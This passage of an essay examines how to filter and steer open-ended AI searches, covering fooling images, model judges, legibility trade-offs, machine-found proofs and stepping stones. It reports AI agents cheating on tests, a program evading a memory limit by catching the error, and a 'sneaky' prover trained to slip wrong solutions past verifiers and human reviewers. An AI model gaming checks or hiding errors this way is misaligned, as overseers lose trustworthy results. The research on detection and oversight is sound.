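An obvious defense is to add judges, and Nguyen and colleagues' data show that this helps more when the judges differ in design. They showed images evolved for one ImageNet classifier to another. When the two had the same design and differed only in their random starting weights, the second gave the same label to 64.4 percent of the images. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, the figure was 20.7 percent in one direction and 17.3 percent in the other, so a second judge of a different design would have disagreed about most of the images.

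That protection weakened once the search could optimize for all the judges together. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images for the average confidence of three networks. After 4,000 generations, the search had produced fooling images with an average confidence of at least 90 percent in 231 of the 1,000 categories. An average that high requires every network to be at least 70 percent confident, so these images fooled all three. Two of the networks were nearly alike, and a more varied set might have been harder to fool. Even so, it seems wise to use one judge only to inspect results, because a search can't adapt to verdicts that never affect which artifacts reproduce.

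Language models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how often AI agents take improper shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Its two model judges agreed on 93.6 percent of runs. People then labeled 31 runs, most of them deliberately chosen to be difficult. Where the two models agreed and everyone gave a clear answer, people shared the models' verdict in 18 of 23 cases. Because the sample was hard, this isn't the judges' normal accuracy, but it shows that agreement between two models can be falsely reassuring. In the illustrative example, a second judge would bring the growth figure of 1.5 below 1 only if it caught more than a third of the bad offspring that the first judge missed.

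Judging is easier when the standards are clear. On unambiguous programming-contest problems in *EvilGenie* (2025), a single judge, GPT-5, wrongly flagged one solution and, as far as the researchers know, missed no cheating. The researchers expect cheating to be harder to detect in larger programs with more complex aims. GPT-5's task was also easier because no search was selecting solutions for their ability to get past it.

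### Retraining on what got through

Nguyen and colleagues also tried training the classifiers to recognize fooling images. They put the images in a separate category, retrained the classifier and ran the search again. With handwritten digits, repeating this 15 times did not help. By then fooling images made up a quarter of the training data, and the search still found new ones that scored 99.99 percent.

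Retraining worked much better on ImageNet, where one round with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. But when the researchers showed the retrained classifier 70 recognizable pictures from Picbreeder, it put 45 of them in the category for fooling images. It had apparently learned what CPPN pictures look like in general, including the good ones. As a filter on Picbreeder, it would have rejected those 45 pictures, along with anything users might have bred from them.

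An exact rule is easier to repair, but a repair closes only the loophole that someone has found. Once the evaluator in the memory project counted the entries, no program could pass with the wrong number.

### Auditing samples

People can check random samples of what the filter admits, but this is most useful after a fault has spread, because rare faults take a long time to find. With 200 bad artifacts among 882,200, a sample of 1,000 has about an 80 percent chance of containing none of them. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, a person would have to look at about 13,200, which takes 55 hours at 15 seconds each. If the number of bad artifacts grew to 11,500 in an archive of the same size, a sample of 230 would be enough.

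It's more efficient to inspect the artifacts most likely to reveal an exploit, such as those whose scores jump or that suddenly have many descendants. In the NetHack case, the researchers discovered the trick when they examined the runs behind their surprisingly good result.

An audit also depends on whether the auditor can recognize errors. Anyone can see that an image of static isn't a lion, but participants in Wen and colleagues' study accepted nearly half of the incorrect programs that the trained model wrote.

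### Weaker selection and narrower choices

Limiting selection pressure reduces the number of offspring in the growth condition. If no artifact may have more than 19, the result is 19 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, and a bad line shrinks on average. Good lines also spread more slowly, though this may hurt the search less than one would expect. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reanalyzed earlier searches in mathematics and systems optimization. It found that independent sampling, which has no parents, often matches evolutionary search while using a fraction of the tokens (the units of text that language model users pay for). Under independent sampling, a bad program that gets through the filter has no descendants. Ishibashi and colleagues had their system pack 26 circles into a square and got higher scores from fewer programs with more thought behind each. This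 also leaves fewer programs to check. But these tasks have a fixed way of scoring results. An open-ended search can't give up parents so easily, because it builds on what it has already found.

Designers can also restrict what the search is able to change. According to *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a paper on evolving code for computer systems, exploits were more frequent and more subtle when a language model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. One program got around a memory limit by catching the error that should have stopped it. But the software has to enforce these restrictions. In the memory project, markers showed which code the model could edit, but the standard prompt didn't mention them and the software didn't enforce them when it applied edits.

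Removing an option is more reliable than penalizing its use. Dharna and colleagues describe an AI controller for an experimental fusion reactor that kept the plasma stable with coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Nobody had thought to write a rule against this, but the physicists could see what the controller was doing and asked the researchers not to use that strategy again. The researchers removed the coils from the controller's options and retrained it, and it still controlled the plasma.

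Some standards don't have to be learned from examples. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system for evolving programs, looked for the largest possible set of points in a grid with no three on a line. Its evaluator built each proposed set and tested it directly, so a set with three points on a line would fail no matter how unusual the program that produced it. Designers can use this kind of check when they can state exactly what counts as acceptable, but nobody knows how to do that for harm or beauty.

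## What does it cost to require artifacts that people can follow?

FunSearch's evaluator could accept a set of points even if nobody understood the program that built it. People who also want to follow the program may have to settle for a worse one. The cost of legibility is the gap between the best artifact a search can find and the best one that a given person can follow, with a given amount of time and help:

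cost = (highest value among all artifacts the search can find) − (highest value among those she can follow).

Suppose a search for faster software finds three programs. One cuts running time by 50 percent, but nobody can follow it. Another cuts it by 40 percent, and a specialist can follow it in a day. The third cuts it by 20 percent, and a newcomer can follow it in ten minutes. Requiring a program that the specialist can follow in a day means giving up 10 percentage points of the reduction, and requiring one that the newcomer can follow in ten minutes means giving up 30. If someone writes a guide that lets the specialist follow the fastest program in a day, the first requirement no longer sacrifices any speed, but writing the guide takes work.

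The effect of this requirement also depends on where in the loop it applies. Keeping unreadable artifacts out of the archive excludes any readable artifacts that would have descended from them. Requiring only the artifacts that leave the system to be readable avoids this loss, but people may then be unable to follow how the search reached them.

### Checking, explaining and learning

Following an artifact can mean checking it, explaining it, or learning from it how to do better. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Anyone can check this by multiplying, but the product doesn't explain how Cole found the factors or help anyone factor the next number. A student may be able to explain the idea behind a long proof without being able to check its details. A chess player may get better by imitating a program's moves without being able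 to say why they work.

Each demand needs its own test. A test of checking measures how often a person accepts wrong artifacts or rejects right ones. A test of explaining measures whether she can answer questions about why the artifact works and what would break it. A test of learning compares how well she does on new problems before and after studying it. Most measurements so far concern checking, which is the easiest of the three to score.

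### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured this trade-off on grade-school math problems. They first trained a language model with a reward only for right answers. Its solutions grew longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Paid reviewers then had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that the reviewers made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

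Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model to convince a much weaker one, in rounds:

1. The weaker model, called the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the main runs it had about a thousandth of the stronger model's computing power in its initial training.
2. The researchers tell the stronger model, called the prover, to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns its reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover earns it for incorrect ones that do.
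3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

The exact reward shows one way that requiring artifacts people can follow can weaken the incentive to be correct. Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem, and the verifier scores them 5, 3, 1 and −1. The average is 2, so their scores relative to the average are 3, 1, −1 and −3. If only the solutions that scored 5 and 1 are correct, the first gets a reward of 3. The other three get −1, the correct one because it scored below average and the other two because they are wrong. The prover therefore gets no more reward for a correct solution that scores below average than for a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse with it.

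Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and reviewers judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, reviewers did as well as they had on the model's original solutions. But the prover was still only 60 percent accurate, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only for right answers, as Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. OpenAI says the prover improved half as much as the model trained only for right answers, which implies a starting accuracy of about 40 percent. Kirchner and colleagues call the shortfall a "legibility tax".

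The results depended heavily on the choice of verifier. When it had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak provers. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that other settings would have helped. Still, the result with the larger verifier is evidence that a capable proxy observer can accept artifacts that people can't follow.

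The verifiers also became harder to fool. After the first round of training, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack the researchers tried, within the limit of 8,000 training steps. Nguyen and colleagues had less success when they retrained their digit classifier on fooling images. But the sneaky prover improved too, and in a pilot study with some design flaws, reviewers became worse at spotting its mistakes. Training for checkability thus also produces a model good at hiding errors.

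The shortfall of 20 percentage points applies to one set of easy problems and to reviewers in a hurry. A reviewer with ten minutes could probably follow more of the hard-to-read solutions, so the shortfall would be smaller for her. Kirchner and colleagues also point out that their model had to solve the problem and present the solution in the same text. A mathematician who had to do all her scratch work in publishable prose would probably solve fewer problems too.

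### Translating the solution afterwards

Kim and Lee separated these two jobs. They trained one model, the solver, only to get right answers, and did not train it further. They trained another, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work without changing the answer, so that a small verifier could check it. A sneaky version of the translator again supplied convincing wrong solutions for the verifier to learn from.

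| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver's work after translation | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. The comparison in the last row probably overstates the benefit. Kim and Lee note that the single model couldn't reason privately before writing its solution, which could have caused much of its trouble. They also used fairly small models and didn't test the translations on people, though they observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

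Their method makes the solver's answer checkable, but it doesn't guarantee an explanation of how the solver reached it. The translator has to give the same answer but can use different reasoning. This hardly matters for a math problem, where any valid argument will do. It would matter for a program that screens loan applications, because a plausible justification could hide what the program actually relies on.

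The training also required problems with known answers, because the translator lost reward for making the solver's wrong answers convincing. Open-ended searches seldom have known answers, so a translator used in one would have to apply what it had learned from other problems.

### Reading programs and learning from games

FunSearch's programs were often short enough for mathematicians to read without a separate translator. When its developers read one program, they noticed a symmetry in the construction, restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, and found better ones. But this doesn't show that short programs perform as well as long ones, because a longer, less readable program might have done better still.

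Games provide the best evidence about learning. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, some of which seem to go beyond what chess players already knew. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. This is encouraging, because nobody had designed AlphaZero to be understood. But four players is a small sample, and getting better at these positions doesn't show that they would win more games. The grandmasters also needed a lot of help, since researchers had to find the concepts for them first.

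For Go, the evidence covers far more players. Shin and others found in 2023 that professional players' decisions improved after DeepMind's program AlphaGo appeared. Some of the improvement could have come from memorizing openings, which would count as learning but not as explanation. Hughes and colleagues note that AlphaGo kept finding strategies that beat even people who had learned from its earlier ones. They also suggest that people could learn from it largely because people had invented the game. A search that invents its own games might be much harder to learn from.

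### Proofs that people understood later

In the fall of 2026, AI systems produced many proofs that people had to work hard to read. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents one of them. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and many results in computer science relied on the assumption that no method could do much better. Researchers made a similar assumption about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Anthropic's model Claude found an algorithm that refutes both assumptions. It solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps.

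With a million numbers, that saves about 1 percent before overhead, so hardly anyone will run this algorithm to save time. Its value is almost entirely in what people learn from it about the problem. A correct version that nobody could explain would therefore be much less valuable.

The central idea is fairly easy to state. A known method for multiplying long, thin tables of numbers computes every entry of the result. The new algorithm needs only some of those entries, so it skips the operations used only for the others. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this approach with different algebraic identities and failed, so they recognized what Claude had done. They worked to understand, simplify and strengthen it, removing its reliance on random choices and extending it to answer questions that arrive one at a time. Reductions, which turn one problem into another, then carried the speedup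 over to many other problems, such as comparing tree-shaped data.

Here, making the result readable took experts' time but didn't weaken it, and the readable version does more than the original. In another case, there was a small loss. In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) describes using a non-public Anthropic model to settle a question about quantum computers. The conjecture implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary computers at answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. It concerns polynomials of degree d whose inputs are bits. The proof shows that if a polynomial's output varies enough, some bit has an influence on it of at least roughly 1/d⁶.

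Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, worked through this proof with some help from Anthropic's public models. They organized it into four main steps and related each to earlier research. They chose to make the ideas clear rather than optimize the numbers, so their bound is weaker. If their bound were 1/d⁸, for example, the guarantee for d = 10 would be 100 times weaker. Both versions still prove the conjecture, which requires only some fixed power of d. Anyone who needs the stronger bound can still use the original proof.

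### What a proof checker leaves open

The PSI proof also came with a version in Lean, a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. A person checking such a proof only has to make sure that the definitions and the final statement mean what she thinks they mean, and can leave the steps in between to the program. Almost no work is therefore needed to make the proof readable for checking, because even an unreadable proof can pass.

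Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, knows that the conjecture he posed with Andris Ambainis is true, but when he wrote about the proof he couldn't yet have explained why to a student. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he trusts the proof because it has a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone over it and understood it. He had not yet understood the proof himself, and he says he is no longer an expert on his own conjecture.

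People had understood less a month earlier, when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on a single day. Aaronson (2026) wrote on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs had a human reader who understood them. Some, but not all, had Lean certificates. One settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. She asked a model what one component of the proof achieved, and it pieced the answer together from claims all over the paper.

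This kind of help makes a proof easier to follow, but someone also has to check the model's summary. If it is wrong, the reader may come away with a false explanation of a true theorem, and the Lean certificate won't reveal the error because it covers only the proof.

The requirement can also become easier to meet with time. Anthropic and OpenAI both posted proofs that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is roughly that certain logic problems take exponentially more time to solve as they grow. According to *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026), a simpler refutation existed one month later. Anyone judging by the first proofs would have overestimated how hard the result had to be to follow.

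But people were waiting to read each of these results because it answered a question they already cared about. Few artifacts of an open-ended search would have such readers. An expert who needed a week to read each of OpenAI's 372 results would take about seven years to read them all. Gangloff observes that AI agents already produce conjectures and lemmas faster than anyone can read them. He also argues that the aim of mathematics is to produce a minimal set of concepts from which people can rebuild the rest of the subject, rather than to record everything that is true. By that standard, even a long list of certified theorems is only raw material for mathematics until people have digested it.

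### A conference that tests for explanation

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to ask for explanation separately from correctness. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the change to AI tools, which now let people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone studies it. Such authors might be unable to answer basic questions about their results, and the conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another.

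For the 2027 conference, every submission therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them has to give the talk on camera. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

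That last rule has an acknowledged drawback. The conference may turn away a correct and important theorem because its authors can't explain it, and accept a less important one instead. The loss is probably small, since submissions are public and other people can still read the paper and write a better account.

The video also takes much less time to review than a proof. STOC lists 1,665 submissions. If one person watched each video, that would take 555 to 833 hours, or about 6 to 8 hours for each of the 99 members of the program committee. Checking a single long proof can take longer than that. But a recording is a weak test of understanding, because an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote, and nobody can interrupt with a question. A short live interview would be harder to fake, though it would take more of the reviewers' time.

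### Does a search stop being open-ended when people can't follow it?

Hughes and colleagues argue that a system stops being open-ended for human observers once they can no longer learn from it. Whether this is right depends on what people are unable to do.

People could use a proof checker to certify every proof in a stream without reading any of them, and still be no better at predicting the next one, so the stream would fail the learnability condition. Adding a proof checker to a search makes every artifact trustworthy, but it doesn't keep the search open-ended for people.

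The argument is weaker when people can get better at predicting artifacts but can't explain them. Such artifacts still count as learnable, because learnability requires only that predictions improve. Anyone who also wants oversight would have to require more than learnability.

The definition also counts how many artifacts an observer has seen, but not how long she has studied each one. If the exponential time hypothesis were refuted, the first proofs might teach most computer scientists almost nothing, while a simpler proof a month later could teach them a lot. If such simpler proofs count as part of what the system produces, a search can remain open-ended for people even though they can't read its raw output. This fits Hughes and colleagues' suggestion that a system should help its observers keep up.

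But the experts who explained the machine proofs of 2026 had somewhere to start, because the proofs answered questions that people had asked and some used methods that people had developed. An open-ended search builds on its own artifacts. If it produces 100 proofs a week, people digest five of them, and each new proof relies on two earlier ones picked at random, the chance that people have digested both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. For nearly every new proof, they would first have to read something they had skipped, which would usually rest on other proofs they had skipped. The experts in 2026 rarely had to do this, so how quickly they caught up may be a poor guide to how people would fare after a search had run on its own for a year.

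## Does steering give up the open-endedness that was wanted?

Steering can keep a search from going beyond what people can understand and endorse, but it may also stop the search from reaching the results that made it worth running. Stanley and Lehman make this case in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, arguing that the stepping stones to a great result rarely resemble it. A filter that judges artifacts by their present worth will therefore discard some stepping stones, and people won't notice the loss because they can't see where those stepping stones would have led.

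Several results fit this argument. Most of Picbreeder's top-rated pictures had parents that weren't top-rated, and searches aimed at known pictures usually failed to find them again. Hughes and colleagues point to POET, which evolves obstacle courses and regularly moves its agents from one course to another. The agents eventually cross courses they couldn't have learned to cross by training on them directly.

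### How many paths survive a filter?

Suppose a great result is 20 steps away and a filter passes each step with a probability of 0.9. The chance that the whole path survives is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. If ten independent paths lead to the result, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 73 percent.

Both figures change a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | One path survives | At least one of ten survives |
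|---|---|---|
| As above | 12% | 73% |
| The filter passes each step with a probability of 0.7 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| The ten paths share their first ten steps | 12% | 34% |
| The search gets two tries at each step, and the filter judges each try afresh | 82% | nearly 100% |
| The filter either passes a whole path (90% chance) or blocks it | 90% | nearly 100% |

The original figures are probably too optimistic for a judge of taste. Stepping stones often look unremarkable, so such a judge may pass them less often than other artifacts, and it will tend to reject a near copy of a stepping stone for the same reason it rejected the first. The figures may be too pessimistic for a simple rule. A ban on network connections blocks only the paths that need them, which is closer to the last row. These probabilities are hard to measure in a real search, because a filtered search leaves no record of what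 the rejected artifacts would have produced.

### Removing every step backward

Biologists have tested the argument with digital organisms, which are self-copying programs that mutate and compete. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) compared ordinary populations with populations in which the software replaced every harmful mutation with a neutral or beneficial one. This amounts to a perfect filter on present worth, and it even gave the filtered populations some extra beneficial mutations. The ordinary populations still reached much higher fitness.

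The researchers then traced the line of descent from the first organism to the most successful one in each population, and undid each harmful mutation on that line to see what difference it had made. In a blog post about the study, Covert reports that 50 populations, each evolving for 45,000 generations, produced only 36 harmful mutations that later proved useful. Just 11 of these were necessary for evolution to continue, and nobody could have predicted which ones. A filter can therefore do serious damage by rejecting a few necessary steps, even if it is right about almost everything else it rejects.

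The experiment filtered for fitness, which was also how the researchers measured success. A filter against danger would reject different artifacts, and nobody knows whether dangerous artifacts are stepping stones as often as unfit ones. The ordinary populations also got rid of most unfit organisms, but a harmful mutation usually lasted a few generations first, which sometimes gave a second mutation time to turn it into an advantage. A search might keep many of its stepping stones by delaying each rejection for a few generations, though this wouldn't be safe for artifacts that can do harm in the meantime.

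### Choosing only the best parents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested a milder filter on coding agents that rewrite their own code. The search made one new agent in each of 80 rounds and scored it on two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. The first agent solved 20 percent of SWE-bench and 14 percent of Polyglot. The table shows the best scores under three rules for choosing parents.

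| Agent chosen as parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Any in the archive, with better odds for high scores and few offspring | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest that can still edit code | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The first rule gives weak agents a real chance of becoming parents. An agent that solves 20 percent of the tasks and has no working offspring is about as likely to be chosen as one that solves 50 percent and has nine. On SWE-bench, the line that led to the best agent included two agents that scored worse than their parents. The gap between the first two rules on Polyglot is only four tasks out of 50, or 8 percentage points, but three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap probably isn't due to luck alone.

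Even the best-performing version discarded nearly half of the new agents because they could no longer edit code. The search lost no stepping stones this way, since an agent that can't edit code can't produce offspring in this system. The share of artifacts a filter rejects is therefore a poor measure of how much the filter harms the search.

All three versions worked toward the same scores, so the experiment compares broad and narrow selection and doesn't test human steering. But it suggests that people who want to favor certain artifacts should raise those artifacts' odds of reproducing and still give the others some chance.

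*Huxley-Gödel Machine* describes the underlying problem as a mismatch between an agent's current score and its potential for further improvement. It proposes judging an agent by the scores of its descendants. Suppose one agent scores 50 and its descendants average 45, while another scores 40 and its descendants average 55. The new measure favors the second agent despite its lower score. But an agent must have descendants before the measure applies, so it can guide a search toward good stepping stones but can't stop dangerous artifacts from producing descendants.

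### Most of the space is worthless

The main reply to Stanley and Lehman's argument is that an unsteered search may find nothing. When Picbreeder's developers chose parents at random, the pictures didn't look like anything. Even a search guided by a score can be very wasteful. Sheth and colleagues note that FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible.

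Whether a filter helps depends on how much computing power it saves. If each promising path has only a 12 percent chance of surviving the filter, the search has to follow more than eight times as many promising paths for more of them to survive than without it. Suppose 95 percent of the computing power normally goes to dead ends, and the filter removes them all immediately without using any computing power itself. The search can then follow 20 times as many promising paths, and about 2.4 times as many will survive as without the filter. If only 80 percent goes to dead ends, the search can follow five times as many, and only about 0.6 times as many will survive. The benefit also depends on whose taste guides the search, since the default model in the Picbreeder replication by Earle and colleagues added far less variety than people had.

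Removing constraints doesn't guarantee variety either. *Structure Liberates* (2026) trained language models on two kinds of examples of how research ideas develop. One kind was constrained to reconstruct the path to a real paper's contribution, and the other explored freely from the earlier literature. The models trained on the constrained examples produced more diverse and more novel ideas. According to the paper, this is likely because each constrained example led to a different real discovery, while all the free exploration came from a single teacher model with its own tendencies. This suggests that a search without human constraints may still be limited by the tendencies of the model that runs it, though the paper compared training data and doesn't show how a filter affects a search.

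Herrmann and Schmidhuber, who object to any filtering by people, also rule out human-designed training tasks. They doubt that a language model's sense of what is interesting, which it learned from people, can tell promising directions from dead ends in fields where people have no intuitions. This objection is serious because a judge has no examples from those fields to learn from. But they also point out that a model trained carelessly on its own output deteriorates, so their ideal system still needs a way to choose what to learn from. Their criterion, expected progress in compression, would sometimes abandon material just before a late breakthrough. A search without human filtering would therefore still lose some stepping stones, though different ones.

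### If people are the observers

Another reply is that the goal never included artifacts beyond human understanding. Hughes and colleagues propose defining open-endedness by what people can learn. Under that definition, steering a search back toward what people can follow gives up no open-endedness.

This settles the question by choosing the observer. A more capable observer might have gone on learning from the artifacts that the steering prevented, and the definition doesn't measure the value of that learning. People may also want things they can't understand. A patient can benefit from a drug even if nobody knows how it works, and requiring legibility means losing some benefits of this kind.

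The reply also applies only to the results of a search. Readable artifacts can have unreadable ancestors, so keeping unreadable artifacts out of the archive can also prevent the search from finding readable ones that were part of the goal by any definition.

### Filtering what leaves instead of what breeds

People can avoid much of this loss by letting every artifact breed and filtering only what leaves the system. Constrained search does something similar when it keeps infeasible designs as parents. Filtering at the exit also gives reviewers more time for each artifact. Reviewers with 100 hours have 3.6 seconds for each artifact in an archive of 100,000, but an hour for each if only 100 leave.

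Computer security works partly this way. Ecoffet and colleagues mention that security researchers try to disclose software flaws responsibly. Researchers can look for flaws freely and still control how they disclose what they find.

The drawback is that artifacts nobody endorses exist inside the system and keep producing more, so the system has to be well contained. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access. Containment is a much weaker safeguard for artifacts such as the design of a dangerous virus. For those, people would have to keep the search out of the whole region and accept losing whatever lay beyond it.

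Filtering only at the end also takes more computing. *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) compared the two approaches using a language model that planned moves in the game Risk. On 100 examples, enforcing the constraints during the search took 9.8 seconds and filtering the finished candidates took 13.6. The paper reports that enforcing them during the search also performed better, but warns that overly strict constraints can remove good options. Planning a move is a short task with a fixed aim, so stepping stones probably matter less there than in an open-ended search.

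An exit filter can also be too narrow. Hughes and colleagues argue that a good way of directing an open-ended system must bring unexpected and possibly important artifacts to people's attention. If the filter releases only the artifacts people ask for, the system's best discoveries may stay unseen in the archive.

### Is the triangle really impossible?

Sheth and colleagues hold that some loss is unavoidable. Their "impossible triangle" consists of speed (how quickly the system produces artifacts), novelty (how original they are) and safety (how well the system keeps to its constraints and avoids harm).

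They state the idea in a weaker form, that no system can maximize all three at once, and a stronger form, that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. The weaker claim can be true even if the stronger one is false. For example, no car is at once the cheapest, the fastest and the safest on the market, but engineers can improve a badly designed car in all three respects.

An example shows what the stronger claim requires. Suppose safety depends entirely on human review, reviewers have 40 hours a week, and the search produces 20 artifacts a week. Each artifact gets two hours, which is just enough for a proper check. If the search doubles its speed, each gets one hour. If the artifacts also become so unfamiliar that a proper check takes twice as long, reviewers can do only a quarter of the checking needed.

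| | Artifacts per week | Hours available for each | Hours needed for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Twice as fast | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Twice as fast and less familiar | 40 | 1 | 4 |

The trade-off is strict here because the reviewers' time is fixed, they already use it as well as they can, and nothing else makes the artifacts safe. In mathematics, a proof checker removes the last condition. Better tools can therefore improve safety without reducing speed or novelty, although some limit will probably remain.

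Sheth and colleagues call the trade-off structural, but they don't derive it from their definitions or measure it. Their evidence is the rapid growth of OpenClaw, the AI agent that rewrote its own instructions. It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, while its library of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the library. These figures are worrying, but there is no earlier audit to show that safety fell as the library grew, no slower project for comparison, and no measure of novelty. Hurried work may explain the vulnerabilities just as well as an unavoidable trade-off does.

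*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) provides a better test of part of the claim. Three small language models improved their reasoning by training on their own output for 500 steps. Without a safety constraint, the share of harmful requests they refused fell from 96–99 percent to about 70–75 percent. Adding a reward for safe answers slowed the fall but also reduced the gains in reasoning, which looks like a trade-off.

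Liu and colleagues then tried a different constraint. They identified the internal features that cause refusals, less than 2 percent of the total, and added a penalty for changing them during training. The refusal rate stayed above 95 percent, and the gains matched those of unconstrained training. So how much capability designers give up for a given level of safety can depend on how they enforce it.

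There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Liu and colleagues say they kept refusals of harmless requests below 18 percent, which could still mean more than one in six. They also give two very different values for the strength of the constraint. They measured accuracy on reasoning tasks, so a model that got better at familiar kinds of problems without producing anything new would have scored just as well.

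### If constraint doesn't work

Sheth and colleagues also discuss a more skeptical view, that open-ended systems are so hard to constrain that safety measures will either fail or restrict them enough to destroy the benefits. Someone might think so because, as Ecoffet and colleagues explain, small changes in the starting conditions can spread unpredictably through such a system, although they add that it may also have regularities that people could learn to use.

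Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension with two societies that both want to develop a certain technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share all their findings. In the other, a central agency controls what scientists work on and what they share with each other. The controlled society seems likely to make much less progress, but the free one may also discover and spread more effective weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't show whether the tension can be resolved.

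Sheth and colleagues reply that they want people to study the risks of open-ended AI early, not to place broad limits on it. They say early study could preserve the benefits and prevent excessive regulation after an accident. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't address the skeptics' doubt that the research will produce constraints that work.

The skeptical view doesn't justify running such a search without constraints, though. If no filter can be both safe and useful for a certain kind of artifact, people can still decide not to search for that kind. Sheth and colleagues already base the guarantees they require on the stakes, accepting weaker ones for art and games than for robotics or drug discovery. Hughes and colleagues are generally more enthusiastic about open-ended systems, but they too say that nobody should try to build a powerful one that people can neither understand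 nor guide.
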